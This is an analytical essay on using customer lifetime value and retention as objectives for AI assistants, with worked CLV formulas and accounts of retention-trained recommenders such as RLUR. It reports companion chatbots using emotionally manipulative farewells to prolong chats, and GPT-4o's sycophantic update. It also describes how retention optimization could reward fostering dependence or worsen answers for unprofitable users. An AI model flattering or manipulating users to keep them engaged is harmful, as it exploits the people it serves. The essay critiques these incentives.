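# Customer lifetime value as a training objective for AI assistants, and the harms it does not register

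## The proposal to replace session engagement with long-term customer value

Customer lifetime value (CLV) is the total profit a firm expects from a customer over the whole relationship, discounted so that a dollar next year counts for less than a dollar today. Shops, banks and telephone companies have long used it to decide how much to spend on winning and keeping a customer. Since 2025, some makers of AI assistants and some researchers who train them have moved towards a related measure, which judges an assistant by whether people come back and keep paying over months instead of by how long they chat in one sitting. This responds to a real fault in the older measures, but it is much less clear how it deals with harms that don't make people leave.

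An invented user, Nadia, illustrates the terms. She is a self-employed decorator who does her accounts with an AI assistant. She pays $8 a month, the US price of OpenAI's low-cost plan, ChatGPT Go, according to the company's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026).

Session engagement is what Nadia does within one visit: the messages she sends, the minutes she spends, her clicks, her thumbs up. Retention is the share of users who are still active or subscribed after a given time. If Nadia is one of 1,000 people who subscribed in January, and 700 of them still pay in July, six-month retention is 70 percent. The other 300 have churned, the industry's word for cancelling or no longer coming back. Content platforms tend to measure retention by visits rather than payments. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and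 colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, defines retention as a measure of the user's active choice to use the platform, such as daily or monthly active users. The two methods can give different results, because Nadia may still be paying in July without having opened the app since May.

CLV measures a customer's value in money. Suppose the computing behind Nadia's answers costs the firm $3 a month. Her margin, which is the revenue she brings in (from her own payments or from advertising, say) minus the cost of serving her, is then $5 a month. If the firm expects her to stay for two years, she is worth $120 before discounting. Think with Google, Google's site for marketers, illustrates the shift to long-term value with two shoppers. One buys a single $500 gift for a baby shower, and the other is a new mother who spends $100 every month. On the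 day of the sale the gift buyer looks like the better customer, but after five months the mother has spent just as much.

### The case for counting years

Critics of session engagement object that a bad answer can raise it. Suppose Nadia asks which of her van costs she can deduct from her taxes. A clear answer ends the visit after two messages, while a vague one takes nine more messages to sort out and so scores higher when engagement is measured by message count.

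Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, are a less innocent case. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model say goodbye 1,200 times to the chatbots of six popular apps. They classed 43 percent of the replies as emotionally manipulative (the abstract of a later version puts the share at over a third). In experiments with American adults, such replies multiplied engagement after the goodbye by up to 14. The most effective replies hinted that the chatbot had something more to tell or show. People who got these hints reported more curiosity than people who got a plain farewell, but no more enjoyment. A team measuring minutes and messages would count the hints as an improvement.

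Ratings collected on the spot have a similar weakness. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training labels, which come from a person picking the better of two responses within a single session. These labels favour agreement and smoothness in the moment, even when the person fares worse later as a result.

Suppose the assistant tells Nadia, wrongly and with great confidence, that she can deduct the whole price of the van. She gives the answer a thumbs up, and every session measure looks fine. Ten months later the tax office writes to her, and she traces the mistake to the assistant and cancels. A firm that counts session minutes doesn't register this loss, but a firm that counts lifetime value registers all the payments she would have gone on making. The second firm therefore has a financial reason to answer her question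 correctly, even if nobody there ever wrote a test for tax advice.

The deterrent is only part of what makes this a strong argument. The firm doesn't have to define a good answer in advance, because Nadia's decision to stay already reflects accuracy, tone, price and much that rating forms leave out. The objective is also aligned with the firm's revenue, so the firm is more likely to keep it through a bad quarter than a wellbeing target that costs money. On a flat subscription, the firm even gains when she finishes quickly, since each extra message uses computing and brings in no revenue.

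There is some evidence that the deterrent would bite. In their last experiment De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 American adults a short exchange in which a user of a fictional companion app says she is heading off, and asked how likely they would be to stop using such an app. After a neutral farewell, the average intention to leave was 45.6 on a 100-point scale. It rose to 73.8 when the chatbot tried to restrain the user and to 70.0 when it pleaded neglect. If those intentions carry over into behaviour, a firm that watched churn would drop both tactics, while a firm that watched session length might keep them. (It is a considerable "if": people were reacting to one message from an app they had never used.)

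The curiosity hook prolonged chats more than any other tactic, and participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. Yet their intention to leave, the long-run measure, was 43.0, which was not statistically different from the neutral group's. For Nadia's cancellation to work as a deterrent, she has to notice the harm, trace it to the assistant, have somewhere better to go, and then leave. If any of these steps fails, the result may be a churn-neutral harm, meaning harm to a user that changes neither how long they stay nor what they spend.

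### Who has said what

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to change how it gathers and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not define that phrase.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) followed with a fuller statement. It says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes a return as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It expects people whom ChatGPT really helps to "subscribe for the long haul".

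OpenAI reasons that if the assistant helps you, you will stay. Using subscriptions or return visits to measure help requires the converse, that people who stay have been getting help. The first claim can be true while the second is false. Good restaurants fill up, for example, but a restaurant may also be full because it is the only one at the station. Much of the dispute over lifetime value as an objective is about how often the converse holds.

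OpenAI's later statements use the same language, but its meaning varies. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, launched the Sora video app in autumn 2025, he listed long-term user satisfaction as a principle and, unusually, said what would count. In *Sora 2*, he wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives are better than they would have been without the app, and that OpenAI would discontinue the service if it could not bring that about. In January 2026, when OpenAI announced tests of advertising in ChatGPT, it named one of its principles "Long-term value" and wrote under that heading that it does not optimize for time spent and puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

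*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may have no wish to learn to write it, so relying on Claude may be fine for them, but the same reliance may not be fine for someone who has said they want to improve. This is a standard for the model's conduct, and return visits alone do not meet it.

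The evidence from Google and Meta is thinner. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that the Gemini assistant had "no plans" for advertising and warned that rushing it could undermine trust, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026). His argument appeals to long-run value but does not commit Google to any measure of it. That August, Google celebrated a count of monthly users in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). In 2025, Meta was testing chatbots that message users first to follow up on earlier conversations. Leaked guidelines for the training project listed better "re-engagement and user retention" as an eventual benefit, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, which drew on reporting by Business Insider.

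Researchers have begun to train on such outcomes directly. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that a new policy for a conversational agent raised the share of users returning after one day by 2.15 percentage points and after seven days by 2.60. "Long-term" in this line of work can mean a week. *Position*, however, lists retention goals next to usage-based pricing among the product incentives that cause short-horizon behaviour, because they reward quick, frictionless exchanges that keep people satisfied and engaged.

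### Three things called long-term value

Some of this disagreement is about what "long-term value" means. The term can refer to the firm's future profit from Nadia, her return visits, or what she wants when she thinks it over. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, uses the last meaning in *Long-Term User Value* (2025) and holds that behaviour alone is not enough evidence of such value.

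Profit and visits can easily diverge. If Nadia moves to a free plan and asks fifty questions a day, her visits go up, but the firm may well lose money on her. If she forgets about her subscription and never visits, the firm earns $8 a month from her and spends nothing to serve her. Neither profit nor visits shows whether, on reflection, she is glad of the arrangement. The firm's records would be the same whether she was delighted to hand over her bookkeeping for good or had meant to learn it so that she could one day take on staff. In the second case, she might notice after two years that she still can't read her own accounts.

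The firm can log visits and payments, but it cannot log Nadia's considered judgment. Lifetime profit is partly a forecast, but the firm can check that forecast as the months go by. The firm can ask Nadia for her judgment, but a survey only captures what the users who reply say on the day they are asked. Altman's test for Sora is even harder to apply, because people must compare their last six months with six months they did not live through.

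A company can be tempted to promise value that users would endorse on reflection while measuring how often they return. In 2026, CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, offered a "cynic's take" on OpenAI's advertising principles, in which "long-term value" means optimizing for retention, then for conversion to paid plans, then for revenue per user. The clinic was parodying the wording and had no evidence from inside the company. But the wording permits that reading, because a ban on optimizing for time spent still allows optimizing for return visits and profit.

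### Four levels at which a metric can be the objective

Even with the meaning fixed, "optimizing for retention" describes several practices. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can maximize a metric. They were writing about ranked feeds, but their scheme also applies to assistants with one adjustment to the lowest level.

The top-level goal is a company total, such as daily users or revenue. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A goal like this does not by itself change the assistant's answers. Staff might meet it with a cheaper plan, a marketing campaign or a chattier model. Because new sign-ups count too, they might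 also meet it while existing users leave at the same rate as before.

One level down, a team measures progress toward its goal against a holdout, a random group of users whom the firm keeps on the old version, typically for six to twelve months. If Nadia is in the holdout, she keeps using last spring's assistant, and the team compares her group's activity with everyone else's. New sign-ups and seasonal swings affect both groups alike, so the difference reflects the combined effect of everything the team built. The comparison does not show which change was responsible.

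The launch decision is quicker. The firm runs an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions on live users, usually for one or two weeks, and releases the winner. Return rates mattered at this level too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the GPT-4o version that OpenAI later withdrew had stood out in A/B tests partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. But in two weeks a monthly subscriber reaches at most one renewal date, and Nadia's letter from the tax office is still ten months away. The retention figure from such a test is a proxy, a quickly measured signal used in place of the slow outcome.

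At the lowest level, the metric becomes a score inside the algorithm. A feed might rank posts by the predicted probability that the user will click on each one. An assistant has no posts to rank, so the nearest equivalent is the reward model, which is trained to score the assistant's answers. Those scores are then used to train the assistant or to choose among its answers. A reward model could score each draft reply to Nadia by how likely she is to return next week after reading it.

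Training puts much more pressure on the metric than a launch test does. A launch test picks among a few versions that engineers built with other aims in mind, and someone can still look at the winner and object. Training against a score searches an enormous range of possible replies for whatever raises the forecast, including habits that nobody proposed or reviewed. If curiosity hooks bring people back, a launch test will favour them only when one of the versions happens to use them, whereas training on predicted return can produce them without anyone suggesting them.

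OpenAI's statement that it pays attention to whether people return is compatible with any of the four. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company included return rates in its goals and launch tests, but their reporting does not establish that OpenAI has trained a reward model on them.

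## What enters the lifetime value formula and what drops out

The $120 estimate of Nadia's value assumed that the firm knew she would stay for two years. A real firm knows only that some share of its customers leaves each month, and the lifetime value formula uses that share to estimate what a customer is worth. Suppose Nadia has moved up to a $20 monthly plan and answering her questions costs the firm $8 a month, so her monthly margin, m, is $12. Each month, 95 percent of the people on her plan renew, so the retention rate, r, is 0.95. The firm's monthly discount rate, d, is 0.01, which means $1.01 next month is worth as much to the firm as $1 today.

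Nadia has just paid, so the first $12 is certain. She will pay again next month with probability r, and the firm divides that payment by 1 + d because it has to wait for it. The second payment is therefore worth $11.29 today. The third requires two renewals and two months of waiting, and is worth $10.62. Adding up all the payments gives

CLV = m + m·r/(1+d) + m·r²/(1+d)² + …

The sum has no last term, but there is a quick way to find it. If Nadia renews next month, the firm will be exactly where it is today, with a customer worth CLV. Today's value is thus today's margin plus the discounted chance of having the same customer again:

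CLV = m + CLV·r/(1+d)

Solving for CLV gives

CLV = m(1+d)/(1+d−r)

which here is 12 × 1.01/0.06, or $202.

Firms use several versions of this formula. If the count starts at the next renewal, today's payment drops out and the formula becomes m·r/(1+d−r), or $190. According to the online textbook chapter *Customer Lifetime Value*, subscription businesses mostly use a cruder version that skips the discounting and divides the margin by the churn rate, which would make Nadia worth $240. The chapter warns that this version gives very large values when churn is low. If a firm cuts monthly churn from 2 percent to 1 percent, the calculated value of its customers doubles, whereas with discounting at 1 percent a month it rises by half.

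The weakest assumption in all these versions is that r stays constant. Fader and Hardie (2010), in *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting*, imagine a firm where a third of new customers renew each year with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5. In the first year, 63 percent of the group renews. By the fourth renewal, most of the people likely to leave have gone, so the figure is 80 percent even though nobody has become more loyal. An analyst who applied one average retention rate to these customers would undervalue them by 38 percent. A group's retention can therefore rise year after year while the product does no more for any of its members than it did at the start, which matters for anyone who treats retention as a sign of benefit.

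### When nobody cancels

A subscriber has to cancel or let a payment lapse, so the firm knows when it has lost her. Fader and Hardie call this a contractual setting. In a non-contractual setting, the customer just stops coming, and most people who use AI assistants are in that position. In early 2026, roughly 95 percent of ChatGPT's nearly one billion weekly users were on the free tier, according to Sims's *ChatGPT is getting ads soon, starting with free users*. When a free user stops visiting, the firm can't tell whether she has left for good or just has nothing to ask that week.

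The standard method for estimating whether a customer is still active comes from *Counting Your Customers* (Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo, 1987), which calculates the probability from the number and timing of past purchases. Its model, Pareto/NBD, assumes that each customer buys at random moments, at a steady personal rate, until they leave at a time the firm never observes. Both the buying rate and the chance of leaving vary from person to person. Marketers call such models "buy-till-you-die". For an assistant's free tier, visits can take the place of purchases.

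Suppose two free users each have a 5 percent chance of leaving in any month. One usually visits every day and the other about once a month, and neither has appeared for two weeks. If the firm knew these rates exactly, the model would give the daily visitor about a 1 in 2,000 chance of still being a user, and the monthly visitor about a 97 percent chance. (In practice the firm has to estimate the rates from each person's history and everyone else's.) Now suppose the monthly visitor did leave two weeks ago, furious about a wrong answer. The model's estimate of the chance that she had left would not pass 50 percent until she had been absent for nearly three months. Harm that drives away occasional users is therefore slow to appear in the firm's figures, which don't record why they left.

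With a probability of being active in hand, the firm can value customers who have no contract. Meierer, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Individual Customer Lifetime Values with R*, give the general form:

E(CLV) = ∫ V(t)·S(t)·δ(t) dt

For each future moment t, the firm multiplies V, the cash it expects from the customer if she is still active, by S, the probability that she is, and by δ, a discount factor. It then adds up the results from today onwards. The formula for Nadia is the special case in which cash arrives monthly and S shrinks by the same factor each month.

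Later models change the assumptions about customer behaviour. In a popular variant by Fader, Hardie and Lee, which *Customer Lifetime Value* also describes, a customer can drop out only after a purchase, with some probability each time. *Scalable Amortized Variational Inference for Non-Poisson Buy-'Til-You-Die Models* (2026) covers models that don't assume customers buy at random at a steady rate. Such models would suit someone like Nadia, who asks forty questions in the week her taxes are due and then goes quiet.

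All these models assign higher value to customers with frequent, recent activity. *Customer Lifetime Value* fits one to simulated purchases and estimates that a customer with a 98 percent chance of being active is worth about $1,586, while another with a 44 percent chance is worth about $29, although the first spends only about a third more per purchase. This is a sensible way for a shop to tell customers apart, but on an assistant's free tier, the same pattern of visits could come from someone who benefits a lot from the product or from someone who can't stop using it.

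### How a harm reaches the formula

Let h be the harm that an assistant does to a user, measured in whatever way suits the case, such as dollars lost to bad tax advice, hours of lost sleep or the decline of a skill. Harm may change what users pay, what they cost the firm and how long they stay, so m and r both depend on h. A full account also includes R, the value of the new customers a user brings in, and L, the legal cost the firm expects per user, both in today's money.

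CLV(h) = m(h)·(1+d)/(1+d−r(h)) + R(h) − L(h)

Writing a prime for the change in a quantity per extra unit of harm, the derivative is

CLV′ = m′·(1+d)/(1+d−r) + r′·m(1+d)/(1+d−r)² + R′ − L′

The formula has no term for the harm itself, h. However large it is, it changes the lifetime value the firm calculates only through margin, retention, referrals or legal cost.

Lifetime value depends mostly on retention. In the example, a harm that takes a dollar off the monthly margin costs the firm about $17 per user, while a harm that takes a percentage point off retention costs it about $34 at the starting rate. So the firm should be willing to give up about $2 of Nadia's $12 monthly margin for one more point of retention. Fader and Hardie express this sensitivity as an elasticity, (1+d) divided by the sum of churn and d. Here it is 16.8, so a 1 percent rise in the retention rate makes a subscriber's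 future payments worth about 17 percent more.

An objective built on lifetime value penalizes a harm when CLV′ is negative, rewards it when CLV′ is positive and does neither when CLV′ is zero. The table applies the formula to a one-point rise and a one-point fall in retention, with R and L held fixed, so the gain is slightly more than $34 and the loss slightly less.

| Harm | What changes | Value per user | Difference | Treatment |
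|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users notice it and some leave | r falls to 0.94 | $173 | −$29 | Penalized |
| Users never connect it with the product | Nothing | $202 | $0 | Ignored |
| Users become dependent | r rises to 0.96 | $242 | +$40 | Rewarded |

Supporters of the proposal have the top row in mind. If bad tax answers drive away an extra one percent of subscribers each month, the firm loses $29 on every subscriber, including those who never asked about tax, which gives it a strong reason to fix the answers. But the firm's loss depends on how many people leave, not directly on how much the mistake cost them. An error that costs each of them $50 is as bad for the firm as one that costs each of them $5,000 if both cause the same departures.

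In the middle row, the derivative is zero. Suppose that Nadia loses an hour of sleep because of her late-night sessions with the assistant, but blames work for her tiredness. She renews, pays the same and asks the same number of questions. Even if the harm doubled, the firm could calculate the same lifetime value for her. We need evidence, not just the formula, to determine how common such harms are.

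A harm that does not affect churn can still enter the formula through referrals or legal costs. If one subscriber in ten brings in a friend who would not otherwise have joined, the referral term R is about $20, and the firm loses that much when a subscriber like Nadia keeps her plan but stops recommending it. The true figure is likely to be lower, because the textbook chapter reports that about half of referred customers would have joined anyway, and for those the firm saves only the cost of recruiting them.

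The bottom row is the most troubling because an optimizer would select for it. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer writes that as AI systems move "from novelty to habit, usage becomes deeper and more persistent", and that this predictability strengthens the platform's economics. She is describing customers who find the product useful, as many habitual users do. But a habit Nadia is glad of and one she has tried to break have the same effect on r, so the formula credits the firm with $40 for either.

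Expected legal cost could turn the gain in the bottom row into a loss even if no users left. Suppose one dependent user in 10,000 eventually wins $100,000 from the firm, in today's money. That adds $10 per user to L and leaves a gain of $30. Awards would have to be four times as frequent, or four times as large, before dependence stopped being profitable.

### Harms that arrive late

A harm can be so severe that every user who discovers it quits, and still cost the firm very little if the discovery comes late. Suppose that after five years, at month 60, all of Nadia's fellow subscribers realize that they can no longer do their own accounts, and every one of them cancels. The firm loses the payment due that month and all later ones. Seen from the day they signed up, the loss is

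CLV × (r/(1+d))⁶⁰ = 202 × 0.025 ≈ $5

Of every 1,000 people who subscribed, only 46 remain at month 60, and discounting reduces the value of what those 46 would have paid by another 45 percent. Most of the reduction comes from the earlier departures, since the loss would still be only about $11 without discounting. The 954 who left earlier may have lost some of the same skill, but discovering this would not affect the firm because they have already stopped subscribing.

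A team choosing between two versions of the assistant would therefore accept the month-60 disaster to raise retention now by 0.2 percentage points, a gain worth nearly $7.

The $5 figure assumes that every customer has the same retention rate of 0.95. Suppose instead that half the customers have a rate of 0.98 and the other half 0.92. The average customer is then worth $269, and about 15 percent of the original subscribers remain after five years, nearly all of them from the loyal group. A mass departure at month 60 would cost about $33 per original subscriber. That is only an eighth of the average customer's value, but it is more than the firm loses from the noticed harm in the table. A firm with a core of very loyal users therefore has much more reason to worry about slow harms than the simple formula implies, provided that those users eventually notice.

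### What an average hides

The $202 is an average, and any given subscriber may not be worth that amount. In *Exploring the Distribution of Customer Lifetime Value (in Contractual Settings)*, Fader and Hardie (2017) consider 1,000 people on annual contracts of $100 and calculate an expected value of $362 each. About 37 percent of them leave after one year and are worth exactly $100, while someone who stayed forever would be worth $1,100. The average is the right figure for the firm because it collects the total, but it's a poor guide to what happened to any particular person.

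In a hypothetical case, making the assistant warmer and more encouraging raises monthly retention from 95 to 95.1 percent for all but one user in a thousand. That user was already in a fragile state, and the new manner is disastrous for them, so they leave at once. The higher retention lifts the value of each remaining user to $205.42, and losing the one user lowers the average across the whole group by 21 cents. The change still earns the firm about $3.20 per user, and it would win an A/B test that measured lifetime value perfectly.

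This calculation is the same whether the thousandth user left because she found the tone annoying or because she lost her savings. The most the firm can lose through her departure is the value of her future payments, on average $202, and once she has left, further harm to her changes neither m nor r. The firm could drive away almost 17 users in a thousand before the change began to lose money.

The loss of one customer also wouldn't produce an odd figure that made someone investigate. In Fader and Hardie's example, the whole group is worth about $362,000, with a standard deviation of about $10,300 from chance in who renews. One average customer's departure lowers the total by about a twenty-eighth of that standard deviation, so an analyst couldn't notice it in the total and would have to look for the person instead.

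If the change had slightly annoyed everyone instead of badly hurting one person, the retention rate would have fallen and the firm would have dropped the change. CLV is sensitive to mild harms that many people feel and act on. It is least sensitive to severe harms to a few people, even though most people would want the strongest safeguards against those.

### Whose harm counts for more

The average also gives more weight to people who pay more. If retention and discount rates are equal, CLV is proportional to margin, so the firm loses ten times as much when the same harm drives away a customer with ten times the margin.

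A subscriber can bring in far more revenue than a free user. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that at the end of August 2026, ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users and its advertising business was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is less than $1 per user per year, compared with $96 from a subscriber on the $8-a-month plan. Average advertising revenue per user will be higher where advertising is well established, and it may rise as the business grows. By October, ads were running in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

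Suppose a free user earns the firm 6 cents a month after costs. At Nadia's retention rate, she is worth $1.01 to the firm. A harm that lowers retention by one percentage point then costs the firm 14 cents for her and $29 for Nadia, so about 200 free users would have to suffer it to cost the firm as much as one subscriber. The gap narrows somewhat because a free user may one day start to pay. Even a 1% chance that she takes Nadia's plan is worth about $2 to the firm, twice her value from advertising.

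The differences are larger still among business customers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text the models process, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports from the company's share-offering documents. Five customers supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that net revenue retention was about 900 percent. For every $100 that customers had spent a year earlier, the same group now spent about $900, even after subtracting those who had cut back or left. This measure can rise sharply while many small customers leave. When an employer pays, r depends on the employer's decision, so harm to a clerk affects r only if the employer finds out and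 cares enough to switch.

CLV weights customers unequally by design, since most firms want it for ranking them. Meierer and colleagues describe how firms use it to find their most valuable customers, decide how much to spend on keeping them and minimize marketing to the unprofitable ones. That is reasonable for dividing a marketing budget. But if CLV also guides an assistant's behavior, whether a customer's problem is worth solving depends on how much money the firm expects to make from that customer.

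How people pay determines whether heavy use raises or lowers the margin. With a flat fee, each extra question adds cost but no income. With advertising or usage fees, each extra question also brings in income, so the margin grows with use as long as that income exceeds the cost of answering. OpenAI has all three kinds of income, as Friar sets out.

The $40 gain from dependence that raises r to 0.96 depends on Nadia's use staying the same, but a dependent user probably asks more questions. If she asks 25% more, the cost of serving her rises from $8 to $10, her margin falls to $10, and her value returns to $202, so the firm gains nothing from her dependence. If she asks 50% more, the firm loses $40. On a plan where the margin rises in step with use, asking 25% more raises her margin to $15 and her value to $303, a gain of $101. The same dependence can therefore lower her value, leave it unchanged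 or raise it, depending on how the firm charges for her use.

A flat fee thus gives some protection against compulsive use, but it does nothing for a user who depends on the assistant and asks it little, and it can give the firm a reason to drive away its heaviest users. Someone who pays $20 and costs $25 to serve has a margin of minus $5 and a lifetime value of about minus $84. Keeping her longer lowers that value, so a harm that drives her away at once saves the firm about $84. *Customer Lifetime Value* notes that a firm should be willing to let go of customers who cost more than they bring in. The firm's staff could act on that by capping her usage or raising the price, but a system trained only to maximize lifetime value could reach the same result by giving her worse answers.

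## How recommender systems are trained on return visits and lifetime value

To train a system to maximize lifetime value, engineers have to find out which of its choices raised that value, and soon enough to use the result in training. They have worked on this problem longest in recommender systems, the software that picks which films, songs or posts to show each user. Netflix, Spotify, Pinterest, Meta and the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou have all published methods for training such software on whether people come back. Most of these methods train on events that happen within minutes or days, because the outcome the firm cares about takes months to appear.

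### Why retention is a poor training signal

Suppose Nadia also pays for a film service. In one month it shows her several hundred titles, she watches six of them, and then she renews. To learn from the renewal, the service has to decide which of its recommendations deserve credit for it. Perhaps none do, because she stayed for a series her sister told her about.

Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe why it was difficult to optimize Spotify's recommendations for long-term results. A single recommendation is a tiny part of someone's experience over 60 days, so its effect is hard to detect among everything else that changes what people do. Successes are also hard to attribute. If a listener still follows a podcast two months after finding it, the cause could be the first recommendation, a later reminder or the playlist that came before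 either. Separate teams also run the home page, the search page and the playlists, and each optimizes its own part for immediate results, although retention depends on all of them.

Retention data is noisy, so detecting a small change takes a very large experiment. Suppose a change to the whole service raises monthly retention from 95 to 95.1 percent. By a rough calculation, a firm needs about 740,000 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase at the usual significance level. If swapping one recommended title for another makes one extra person in 100,000 renew, the firm needs about 7.5 billion people in each group. Real systems avoid needing such large groups by pooling many recommendations and assuming that similar ones have similar effects, so their results depend on that assumption.

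Retention also changes for reasons unrelated to the software. On a large short-video platform, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *AURO* that the average chance of a user returning the next day could be as low as about 70 percent one week and as high as about 81 percent the next. Engineers usually hope to detect improvements of a few hundredths of a percent.

Netflix has long used retention to decide which changes to release. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, describe A/B tests that focus on retention and medium-term engagement. Training a recommender on retention is harder. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, call retention their "north star" but conclude that optimizing for it alone is impractical. They want a reward that responds to individual recommendations, which a monthly renewal barely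 does. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, which describes a newer Netflix recommender built on a language model, call true long-term metrics "noisy and delayed". Pan and colleagues also point out that a system that waits weeks for complete feedback goes stale and does especially badly with new titles.

### Reinforcement learning and the value of a customer

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions by the total reward that follows them, including rewards that come much later. Its history overlaps with that of lifetime value. Ronald Howard invented one of reinforcement learning's basic methods in 1960. He later said he was inspired by a real problem at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, which was deciding which customers should get a catalogue, as Maystre and colleagues recount in their history of the field. A catalogue costs money today and may pay for itself only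 if it turns an occasional buyer into a regular one.

The mathematics extends the equation CLV = m + CLV·r/(1+d) by adding a state, s, which describes the customer's current situation, and an action, a, which the firm chooses:

V(s) = max over a of [ m(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′)/(1+d) ]

P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the customer moves from state s to state s′ if the firm takes action a. The sum runs over all the states she might move to, and the firm picks the action that maximizes the bracketed expression.

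Suppose Nadia has drifted away from her $20 assistant plan and has only a 70 percent chance of renewing. If she renews, she is back to normal and worth $202. If the firm does nothing, her value is 12 + 0.7 × 202/1.01, or $152. A $10 discount this month cuts the margin from $12 to $2, but if it raises her chance of renewing to 80 percent, her value becomes 2 + 0.8 × 202/1.01, or $162. A system that maximized lifetime value would offer the discount, while one that maximized this month's margin would not.

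Marketing researchers have applied this reasoning to real customers for decades. Maystre and colleagues cite work from 2000 that modelled lifetime value this way, and a 2020 study in which Yang and colleagues used long-term forecasts to choose promotional discounts at the Boston Globe. Lifetime value suits such decisions because the firm has few possible actions and knows what each one costs. A recommender chooses among thousands or millions of items, and nobody can say how many dollars a cooking video adds to a user's value, so the engineers who applied reinforcement learning to content recommendation mostly measured return visits instead of money.

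### Rewarding a quick return

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first such systems, RLUR, which Kuaishou runs in its app. Each time a user asks for more videos, RLUR receives her state, which includes her age, gender, location and viewing statistics, and what she did with the videos from her last three requests.

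For each candidate video, eight other models have already predicted how long she will watch, whether she will like it, comment on it, follow its creator and so on. RLUR gives each model's predictions a weight between 0 and 4. The app adds up the weighted predictions and shows her the six videos with the highest totals. Learning to choose eight numbers is far easier than learning to choose among millions of videos.

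The reward is based on T, the time between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. RLUR tries to make this sum as small as possible:

T₁ + γ·T₂ + γ²·T₃ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.95, which worked best in Kuaishou's tests. The weights in the sum add up to 20, so RLUR optimizes over roughly the next 20 sessions. For someone who opens the app five times a day, that is four days, which is long-term only compared with optimizing for clicks.

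Once a subscriber renews, retention can't improve any further that month, but the time between visits can always be shorter. On the second measure, a user who checks the app again after 20 minutes scores better than one who leaves satisfied and returns the next evening.

Cai and colleagues corrected for several problems with this signal. Some people return late for reasons unrelated to the videos, so RLUR divides each gap between visits by a predicted gap. To make the prediction, a model estimates the chance that a user will stay away longer than some threshold. If the threshold is ten hours and the chance is 40 percent, the user's expected gap is at least four hours, so RLUR divides the actual gap by four. A cap keeps one very long absence from dominating the training. Very active users return quickly whatever they see, so the system trains separate policies for more and less active users.

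The delay was harder to fix because the reward arrives only when a user comes back, usually hours later, by which time the policy may have changed. RLUR gives less weight to data that the current policy would have been unlikely to produce. It also adds faster rewards for seconds watched, for likes, follows, comments and shares, and for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the live system, these rewards have the same nominal weight as the time to return. RLUR therefore still trains on session engagement, which it was built to move away from, because learning from return visits alone was too slow.

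In a live comparison with an older method of setting the weights, the benefits of RLUR took more than three months to level off. After about 100 days, users with RLUR opened the app 0.45 percent more often, and there were 0.2 percent more daily active users. One-day retention was 0.053 percent higher, and seven-day retention was 0.063 percent higher. These changes are tiny for any one person, but Cai and colleagues consider a 0.01 percent gain in retention significant on a platform of this size.

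RLUR is now the baseline for newer methods. *AURO* addresses week-to-week changes in user behaviour. It adds a component that groups situations by how well the current policy is expected to perform in them, so the policy can adapt when behaviour shifts and those expectations change. To test new weights more cautiously, it generates several candidates and uses only the one with the best predicted result. In a two-week test on a platform averaging 25 million daily active users, Xue and colleagues found that AURO raised seven-day retention by about 0.014 percent and comments by about 0.84 percent over RLUR.

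Another successor, *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024), divides credit for a user's return among the recommendations in a session. It treats the session as a path through a series of states and trains a model to assign each state a quantity called flow. The flow at the end of the session must match the retention reward, and the flows between neighbouring states must balance, so the reward spreads backwards and each recommendation gets a share. On a live video platform, the method raised next-day retention by 0.015 percent at one stage of ranking and by 0.002 percent at another, though the second rise wasn't statistically significant. Watch time rose by 0.558 and 0.224 percent respectively.

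This method's objective also includes watch time, and an experiment in a simulator suggests why engineers are reluctant to drop it. When Liu and colleagues removed the immediate rewards and trained on retention alone, simulated users took 4.7 percent longer to return than they did with both signals.

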